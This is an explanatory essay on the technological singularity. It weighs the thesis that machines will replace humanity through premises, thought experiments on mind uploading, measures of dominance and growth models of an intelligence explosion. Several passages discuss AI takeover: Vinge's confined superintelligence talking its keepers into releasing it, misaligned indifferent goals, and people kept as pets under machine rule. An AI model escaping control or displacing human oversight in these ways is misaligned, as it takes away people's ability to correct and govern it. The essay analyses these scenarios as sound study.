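# Will a technological singularity replace humanity? The machine-replacement argument and the human-centred alternative

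## What the singularity is and what the replacement thesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Most writers who expect a singularity think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), because machines able to design machines would build better successors, and build them faster each time. Others think it will come from physical production, where robots and automated factories might one day make more robots and factories without human labour. The replacement thesis holds that a singularity will most likely cause humanity to lose its place as the dominant species or to go extinct.

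The fear that machines will take over is older than the term "singularity". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. Turing referred to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* for a picture of machines in charge. The term "singularity" at first had nothing to do with thinking machines.

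### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity", as applied to technology, comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that the trend gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence from a long memorial that is mostly about mathematics. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for a London think tank, writes that von Neumann forecast the event, which is a stronger claim than Ulam made. Ulam does not mention machine intelligence in the passage or say whether people would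 be better or worse off afterwards.

The idea of a machine that designs better machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a rough version of the argument, Good (1962) suggested that if we could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times the money we could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and then of a baby Newton. If we educated that machine, taught it how it was made and asked it to design a larger and more economical one, science would develop explosively. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its lasting form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence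 explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People tend to leave out this condition when they quote the passage, though most of the later dispute is about whether anyone can meet it. The paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

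Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's machine, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the paper, Vinge argues that greater-than-human intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and that without it technical progress would bring only a glut of riches. Such intelligence might arrive through computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He argues for its importance by analogy. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that did the same at much higher speed would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals, and Vinge wrote that at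 that point "our models must be discarded".

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His essay also describes what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex design work, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "wakes up".

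The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership. "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of his best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil derives it from his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological evolution speeds itself up. He dates it to 2045 and expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Vinge had opened by announcing that the human era would end, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and the resulting world to be "still human".

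### Three meanings of one word

These writers use "singularity" in more than one sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, sorted the uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first defines the singularity as accelerating change. Technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The second defines it as a limit to prediction, called an "event horizon" after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no signal escapes. This school holds that technology will soon produce minds smarter than ours, and that the future those minds make will be different in kind. The third defines it as Good's intelligence explosion.

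Each school makes a modest claim and a strong one. The strong claim about acceleration is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The strong claim about prediction is that the future becomes wholly unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being as smart as it is. The strong claim about the explosion is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky argues that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's rate of progress in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what the second school considers unpredictable, and is assuming a pace that, according to the third, faster minds would long since have exceeded.

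If nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, then nobody can know that machines will replace humanity. A defender of the replacement thesis therefore has to give up the strong claim that nothing after the singularity can be predicted, and hold that at least the fate of people can be.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, draws the lines a little differently, and separates a rise in intelligence from a rise in speed. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

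2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings would fit inside four years. This would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but, as Chalmers says, physics rules it out because energy and signal speed are finite. The sequence might still run far past human ability before it meets a physical limit. Chalmers uses "singularity" only in this moderate sense, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion.

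Eden finds three elements in every careful account: acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. Eden also warns that people use "singularity" for two opposite prospects, one in which artificial minds surpass humans and another in which humans enhance themselves to surpass their present abilities. The replacement thesis is about the first, although a sceptic may ask how much of humanity would be left after the second.

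### Superintelligence, self-improvement and alignment

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Chalmers calls a machine that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+". He reserves "superintelligence", or "AI++", for a machine at least as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. He judges intelligence here by behaviour alone. Whether such a machine has conscious experience makes no difference to what it could do to the world.

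Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. It can involve whole laboratories and factories as well as programs rewriting their own code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip design, or expands chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, and chip production would probably come last. The software loop is also the fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip plant.

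Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. It is the modern, more demanding form of Good's requirement that the machine be "docile enough". Alignment can fail without malice. Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts of the singularity see the danger in an indifferent system whose goals leave people out, rather than in the robot uprising shown in films.

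Singularities can also be divided by what is growing. An *informational singularity* is runaway growth of machine intelligence and information processing, with each gain speeding the next. An *energetic singularity* is runaway growth of energy use and physical production, as machines build more machines. Neither term has a standard definition in the literature, and this report uses both as descriptive labels. They correspond to a division in what writers measure. Eden's list of quantities that various authors have said are accelerating includes intelligence and computation per dollar, which fit the informational kind, and total economic output and the density of energy flow, which fit the energetic kind.

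Growth in information and growth in energy use depend on each other, but they may not keep pace. *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization* (2021) argues that an explosion of one and an explosion of the other are a single phenomenon, because human activity requires both energy and information. It describes this phenomenon in terms of energy because no quantitative theory exists of what information does to humanity. The premise is right, but it shows only that the two kinds of growth depend on each other. If better software alone were enough for a runaway, as Forethought thinks possible, machine intelligence could grow rapidly for a time on existing chips and power stations. The distinction also matters for people. They could lose control of events to a machine intelligence that used little more energy than today's, whereas crowding them out of the land and sunlight they live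 on would take very large physical growth.

### The thesis in four premises

Set out in steps, the replacement thesis says:

1. Growth in machine intelligence or in machine industry will run away.
2. Humans will then no longer steer it.
3. What follows will displace humans or consume what they need.
4. This is the most likely course, not merely a possible one.

The third premise covers two outcomes, displacement and extinction. Under displacement, machines hold the power that humans hold now, though people may live on. In extinction, people die because the matter, energy or environment they need goes to other uses.

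A 2026 opinion essay in Fair Observer accepts every premise of the replacement argument. It predicts a radical and irreversible end to human centrality, compares humans after the singularity to chickens, and concludes that AI will probably finish off the species if nuclear war or climate change does not. The essay's evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. It includes a 2023 open letter that ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and a meeting of company heads at which 42% believed that AI *could* destroy humanity within five to ten years. Both concern what is possible, but the fourth premise needs evidence about what is probable. The essay makes that step in a parenthesis, by first saying that a superior intelligence "may" want control and then assuming that it will.

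The first premise is conditional. Chalmers argues for superintelligence only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Good accepted the premise and thought a docile machine would secure human survival. So even if the first premise is true, it does not by itself mean that humans lose control, and the second premise needs its own argument.

Vinge argues that confining a superintelligent machine would not work. He compares the machine to a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge thinks building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would then build unrestricted ones. The thought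 experiment is good evidence against relying on confinement, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Alignment research studies whether a machine must have such a wish. The point about competition does not depend on that assumption and is harder to answer.

Even if the first two premises are true, the third does not follow. People might lose control of events and still be treated kindly. Vinge calls physical extinction only "one possibility", and the best case in his essay includes benign treatment for those who choose to stay as they are. Kurzweil gives another reason why it does not follow. If the runaway technology is, as he puts it, indistinguishable from ourselves, then nothing separate from us would replace us. That answer works only if people merge with the technology before separate machines get far ahead.

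Simple arithmetic helps in assessing the fourth premise. If a reader gives the first premise a probability of 80%, the second 80% if the first holds, and the third 80% if both hold, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 70% for each step, it is 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how confident one must be at every step before replacement becomes more likely than not. A defender can fairly reply that "most likely" might mean only more likely than any other single outcome, which requires a lower probability. One can also accept the thesis and welcome replacement, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did, seeing intelligent machines as humanity's children.

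The human-centred reply is that people choose, fund, build and regulate technology, so they can keep control of it and develop it for their own benefit. The futures scholar Jennifer Gidley, among others, has argued for such a future. On this view, replacement is a danger that people can avert, and expecting it makes them less likely to try.

The replacement argument is only partly about machines that exist. In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading laboratories they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, while methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Several people in the industry say the singularity has come. Elon Musk posted in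 January that the world had entered it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July, though he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits Yudkowsky's first meaning of the term but not the second or third. The first premise is partly about present systems, since AI already helps to build AI, but whether each gain will speed the next remains an open question. The second is only partly about present systems, because people still set the direction of this work and own the machines that do it. The third concerns systems and industries that nobody has built, and no factory yet reproduces itself without people.

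## What it would mean for machines to replace humanity

The third premise of the replacement thesis covers displacement and extinction. Writers on the singularity also use "replacement" for three other outcomes, in which people gradually change into something no longer human, merge with machines, or deliberately hand the world over. These five outcomes differ in what people would lose and whether anyone could undo the loss, so evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

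### Five outcomes

If machines displace people, people lose control, and perhaps comfort too, depending on how the machines treat them. They might in principle take control back, since they would still exist. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was doubtful. "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back," he said in 1970, as quoted by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

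Extinction would end every human life and prevent all the lives that would have followed. It would also be almost irreversible. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligence could rebuild dead individuals from brain scans, recordings and writings, but a machine that had let humanity die out would need some reason to bring it back. Extinction counts as replacement only if something takes humanity's place. If machines killed everyone and then broke down for lack of repairs, humanity would have no successor.

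In a gradual transformation, genetic engineering, drugs and implants would change each generation a little, until the people alive were no longer human. Nobody would have to die early, and each generation might approve of its own changes. The human kind of life would disappear, though it would be hard to say when. People could reverse the process while unaltered humans or good genetic records remained, but only if the altered majority wanted to.

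In a merger, living people join with machines by getting brain implants or copying their minds into computers. Whether they lose anything depends on whether the merged being is still the same person. A merger can be reversed if the implant can be removed, but not if the procedure destroys brain tissue.

In a deliberate handover, people give machines control because they expect machines to rule better or think machines deserve to take humanity's place. The term describes how the change happens more than its outcome. The loss is the same as in displacement or extinction, except that the people alive at the time chose it, without the consent of those born later. People can reverse the choice only while they keep the power to take back control.

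In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a well-known alternative list of humanity's possible futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These categories describe humanity's condition but not who is in charge, so a healthy, well-fed population under machine rule could count as a plateau.

### Would anyone survive a merger?

Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, people and machines share a world in which people are the lesser beings. In integration, people become superintelligent themselves.

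Chalmers rejects extinction on grounds of self-interest. He compares isolation to a country that shuts out progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people, and it threatens to make human lives less significant. The remaining option is integration, but he writes that to keep up with machines in the long run, people would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

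If the machines are far more capable than humans, people can keep a separate territory only as long as the machines leave it alone, so isolation would not reliably prevent displacement.

Kurzweil answers the replacement thesis by proposing that humans merge with machines. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his old date for the singularity and expects human-level AI by 2029. It describes merged minds that gain unlimited memory and eventually no longer need a body. Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of the book, the philosopher Anna Sarosiek (2025) objects that experience is not a file. She argues that an uploaded mind might reproduce a person's patterns of thought but would lack the senses and the vulnerable body that make anything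 matter to a person. If she is right, a merged being could have nothing human left in it even if it remembered a human life.

Part of this objection is weak. Sarosiek cites Chalmers, who holds that a physical description of a brain leaves its experience unexplained, but he also holds that a computer with the same organisation as a brain would have the same experience. Her political point is harder to answer. Whoever runs a network has access to the minds connected to it, and a state or company with that access could monitor or even rewrite people's thoughts. A merged person might then have less control over their own life than an unmerged one, in which case merger would have caused the displacement that Kurzweil says it could prevent.

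Whether the person survives at all depends on how the merger happens. Chalmers imagines that 1% of Dave's brain is replaced each month by circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months nothing biological is left in it. Write Dave<sub>n</sub> for the person after n months. The argument then runs:

1. For every n below 100, Dave<sub>n+1</sub> is the same person as Dave<sub>n</sub>.
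2. If each is the same person as the one before, Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave.
3. So Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave.

Anyone who denies the first step has to say that one small replacement, even of a single neuron, would kill them.

Chalmers thinks Dave would be unlikely to lose consciousness along the way, because he finds both ways it could happen hard to believe. If consciousness vanished all at once, a single tiny component would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, Dave would go on behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed while his experience gradually disappeared.

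A critic can reply that many small steps may add up to a large change, and that Dave survives less and less with each one. Chalmers answers that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too. But ordinary turnover replaces living tissue with living tissue, and someone who thinks a person is a biological organism will say that this is the difference that matters.

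If Chalmers is right and everyone went through the procedure, *Homo sapiens* would go extinct without anybody dying. Whether machines had replaced humanity would depend on whether "humanity" means the species or the people.

Copying is a harder case than gradual replacement. Suppose a scan of Dave's brain produces a digital mind, which Chalmers calls DigiDave, and leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy with no claim to Dave's house or friends. But then it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn the copy into Dave. One reply is that Dave survives as whichever successor is closest to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Oddly, this makes your survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers the reply that Dave splits and survives as both.

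The opposing argument is that if Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds, and there is no obvious point at which speeding it up begins to kill him. Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive but points out that they cannot both be sound. He leans towards survival. He would happily upload gradually if his body were failing, but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain.

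If the pessimists are right, uploading everyone this way would kill everyone, but the digital successors would still report that all had gone well, so asking them could not settle the matter. The claim that merging will save humanity from replacement therefore depends on a question about personal identity that philosophers have not answered.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) tries to define a successor to humanity without first saying what makes someone human. He starts from the "wide human", the network of people together with their languages, tools, cities, institutions and domestic animals. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to function and contributes to it to some degree. Mobile phones and toothbrushes belong, as do members of *Homo sapiens*, who are also "narrowly" human. People and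 the rest of the network depend on each other. Cities and financial markets need people to run them, and people could not do long division or record a debt without methods that others worked out.

Wide descent takes the place of biological parentage. A being is a wide descendant of humanity if it results from a technical process caused by either a part of the wide human or an earlier wide descendant. Descent can therefore continue through machines built by other machines. An uploaded mind qualifies, and so does an AI designed by another AI.

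Roden's disconnection thesis holds that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if technical change has taken it out of the wide human, or it descends from something that left in this way. Roden (2018) later restates the thesis in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calling such beings "feral technological entities" and requiring them to be agents. Without the agency requirement, a shipwreck or a discarded phone would become posthuman as soon as people stopped using it.

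By this test, no AI has disconnected. Roden noted that the AI of his day needed people to build and maintain it and human-made equipment to power it. AI agents in 2026 still need both.

The definition covers cases that simpler ones do not. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar draws the line where enhanced people can no longer have children with everyone else. Roden replies that this test does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, and that it means less once laboratories can move genes between species. He also allows for slow and partial disconnection. For example, people who came to think without language might leave human society over many lifetimes, with a few still able to talk to the rest of us.

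One objection is that leaving the network may not matter much. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, an essay on Roden's book, doubts that whatever leaves will be stranger than what people might become while staying in it. Roden later conceded a more damaging point in the 2018 paper, that the thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened.

Disconnection and replacement can also occur separately. A self-repairing robot that escaped and operated alone in a desert would be posthuman but would have replaced nobody. A machine government that relied on human technicians would have displaced humanity without disconnecting from it. Roden's thesis explains how something could stop being part of the human world, but explaining who would hold power afterwards requires a separate account.

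Roden concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. He argues that nobody can work out in advance what posthumans would be like, because their nature would emerge only as the process ran. In his view, people have a duty to judge the results of their technology, and they can judge this one only by seeing it. He considers the reply that caution should come first, and answers that a rule against every uncertain technology would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give a technology up. That is a reason to reject such an extreme rule, but it does not answer the milder objection that an experiment is a poor way to learn if nobody can stop it once the result is in.

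### What "dominant organism" could mean

Humanity can lose its place as the dominant species only if it has that place now. Whether it does depends on the measure.

Humans make up a very small share of life on Earth by mass. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes and bacteria about 70 billion. Humans hold 0.06 billion tonnes, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the total, which is about as much as termites or a single species of Antarctic krill.

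The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1996 that bacteria have always been the dominant form of life on "any possible, reasonable or fair criterion" (quoted in Sandwalk's *Learning to Love Bacteria*, 2007). He was probably wrong about mass, since Bar-On and colleagues put the chance that plants outweigh bacteria at about 90%, though their figure for bacteria could be off by a factor of ten. But bacteria make up more than three quarters of all species on Earth, according to the Oxford University Museum of Natural History's *The Untold Story of Bacteria*.

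The gap between technology and living things is narrower in energy. Human technology uses about 16 terawatts, according to Oregon State University's *Technosphere Energy Flow*, which describes this as small compared with the energy that plants and other photosynthesisers store as they grow. BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units* puts this rate of storage at 0.21 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's whole surface, that is about 107 terawatts, nearly seven times as much as human technology uses.

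But people also divert part of what plants capture. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the plant growth that would occur on land without human use with the amount left after farming, forestry and building. In 2020 people took or prevented 19% of that potential growth overall, and 68% on cropland. Plants still capture more energy than people do, but 19% is a very large share for one species to control.

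Humans clearly rank first only in their power over other species. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that human activity has cut the mass of wild mammals to about a sixth of its earlier level and roughly halved the mass of plants. People and their livestock now outweigh wild mammals by more than twenty to one. According to *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*, species are dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the background rate, and habitat loss is a major cause. Bacteria also kill and sustain other species on a vast scale, but people, unlike bacteria, can choose what they do, such as whether to drain a wetland or protect it.

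The thesis must be about this kind of dominance, because machines already exceed people on cruder measures. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* puts the mass of the world's 1.3 billion cars at about 2 billion tonnes. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes. The same study multiplies mass by distance travelled and finds that passenger vehicles move about ten times as much as people themselves do, and about as much as all life on Earth. Humans are still the dominant species because they decide where the cars go.

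It is also doubtful whether a population of machines would be an organism. Organisms continually rebuild themselves from materials they take in, which some theorists call autopoiesis, or self-production. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that current AI systems lack this property because their hardware does not produce or maintain itself. The paper's further conclusion, that such systems have no inner life, depends on a contested theory of mind, but its observation about hardware does not. The paper does not restrict self-production to biological material, so a future machine could have it.

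An organism can depend on other organisms, as people depend on plants. A network of mines, factories and power stations that rebuilt one another without human labour would produce itself as a whole, even if no single machine in it produced itself. People would disagree about whether to call such a network an organism or an industry.

Whether machines count as organisms matters little for displacement, since governments and companies are not organisms and still decide which forests remain standing. Whether machines can produce and maintain themselves matters more for extinction. Machines that cannot repair or power themselves would stop working soon after the last technician died, so they could not outlast humanity for long, even if they had ruled it.

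### Pets and figureheads

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told an interviewer he could picture a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents this as a hopeful image of companionship and loyalty. Minsky suggested that, if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets.

Sparrow argues that even if the machines were kind and people lived long, comfortable lives, the result would still be a disaster. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it does so. A dog may have the run of the house, but only because its owner allows it. In the same way, Sparrow argues, people who depended on the goodwill of a superintelligence would not be free, even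 if that goodwill never failed.

The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere in human choices and whom people could not overthrow. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that God does not exist. But many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that God does exist, and Luck suggests that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

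The comparison has force only for people who would welcome such a God. It also assumes that God is good by nature, whereas engineers would have to make a machine friendly and could fail. The two philosophers disagree about how bad the arrangement would be, but neither denies that the machines would be in charge, so humans kept as pets would have been displaced even if they were happy.

The last case is less clear. People keep every legal power they have now, so parliaments vote, courts sit and owners sign contracts, but everyone follows machine advice on every question. Sparrow considers a similar arrangement, in which AI only carries out what people have decided, and says that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can check it. By that standard, how we judge this case depends on what would happen if people rejected the machines' advice.

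People might follow the machines' advice because it is good, while keeping the knowledge and equipment to manage without it, like a patient who trusts a doctor but could find another. Or they might have followed it for so long that nobody can still judge it, or run the power grid and the hospitals without it. Refusal would then be ruinous, and the legal right to refuse would be worth very little. Roden's test would not pick out this second society, because its machines could still depend on people for repairs and would never have left the wide human. The two societies look the same as long as nobody refuses the advice. People could find out which one they lived in by refusing some of it, and it would be safer to try this early, while they still remembered how to do the work themselves.

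## Runaway growth of machine intelligence: the informational singularity

The replacement thesis starts from the premise of runaway growth, which most of its defenders take to mean growth in machine intelligence. With recursive self-improvement, each gain might bring the next one sooner, but it might also make the next one harder to reach, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Most of the dispute about an informational singularity is over which effect is stronger.

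### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers set out Good's reasoning in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
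4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of the argument holds only if there are no defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so slow progress towards a singularity would not refute the argument.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first step. First, if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so faster. The systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which Chalmers lists as another possible route. They outperform experts on some research problems but fail at others that an experienced person can finish.

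The second step depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning seems to be, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning. He wrote that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had not improved its own algorithms. That was a fair description in 2016, but AI systems have since found faster ways to do the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on, and they now help to train their successors. AI therefore does contribute to its own improvement, though Walsh's objection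 is still a reason to doubt that the process will be fast.

For the third step, let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first machine more intelligent than its makers, and let δ be the size of its lead. If every AI<sub>n</sub> can build an AI<sub>n+1</sub> that is ahead of it by at least δ, enough generations will reach superintelligence. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain were only half as large as the one before, the gains would add up to

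δ + δ/2 + δ/4 + … = 2δ

and the process would stall however many generations followed.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing significant. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Chalmers also reports a parody he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching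 explosion'". Few people would expect one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the brain may explain this, in which case machines could escape them.

The explosion could fail in other ways even if the proportionality thesis is true. Machines might become better at programming without improving at the things people care about, such as doing science or making peace. Disasters, human reluctance, a shortage of energy, or machines' disinclination to build their own successors could also prevent it. Chalmers thinks a lack of will, in people or in machines, is the most likely obstacle.

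Jesse Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argues that this reasoning proves "both too much and too little". If a singularity is likely, Prinz reasons, one has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we probably live in one, and its makers would probably destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers answers that such beings would leave most of their simulations unobserved, as scientists do today, and would have little to fear from the simulated worlds. Prinz also mentions more ordinary ends, such as disease, weapons and environmental destruction. Chalmers's conclusion allows for these, because it holds only if there are no defeaters. They are more of a problem for the replacement thesis, which is about what will most likely happen, so its defenders have to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

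### The growth equation

A simple equation turns the proportionality thesis into a question about one number. Let *I* be the level of machine intelligence and suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here d*I*/d*t* is the speed of improvement, *k* sets the overall pace, and *p* measures how strongly the present level of intelligence affects that speed. If *p* is below 1, machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

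Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *k* = 1 per year. For *p* = 0.5, the solution is *I* = (1 + *t*/2)², which reaches 4 after two years. For *p* = 1, it is *I* = e<sup>*t*</sup>, which reaches about 7.4 in the same time. For *p* = 1.5, it is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which grows without limit as *t* approaches two years because the denominator approaches zero.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
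| First doubling takes | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.59 years |
| Second doubling takes | 1.17 years | 0.69 years | 0.41 years |
| Level after 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Level after 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Level after 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

After six months, the three curves stand at about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8, so early data are weak evidence of which one the world is following.

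Nobody seems to think that machine intelligence will actually become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) interprets the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. Ord also shows that the three cases don't cover every possibility. If the speed of improvement is proportional to *I* multiplied by its logarithm, intelligence grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

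Deciding what to measure is a harder problem. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the shape of the curve depends on how intelligence is measured. Most recent work avoids this problem by defining *I* as the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs to do a given job. Ord remarks that this models a labour explosion, in which the same chips run ever more artificial researchers, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

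### Harder ideas and more researchers

Economists who study innovation commonly assume that the speed of discovery is proportional to

*L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *A* is the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra discovery comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *L* rises in step with *A*, and the two exponents combine:

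*p* = 1 + λ − β

So *p* is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio λ/β, which researchers call *r*, is above 1. Growth runs away if the increase in the supply of researchers outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from training data only once, and they have already gained what they could from it. Thorstad cites the drug industry, where a billion dollars of research bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter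 who works on them.

He is probably right about that, but it shows only that β is above zero, and the sceptic needs β to be larger than λ. The chip industry had to find and train each new engineer, whereas better AI software would itself add researchers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *p* = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. From that starting rate, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated and met no other obstacle.

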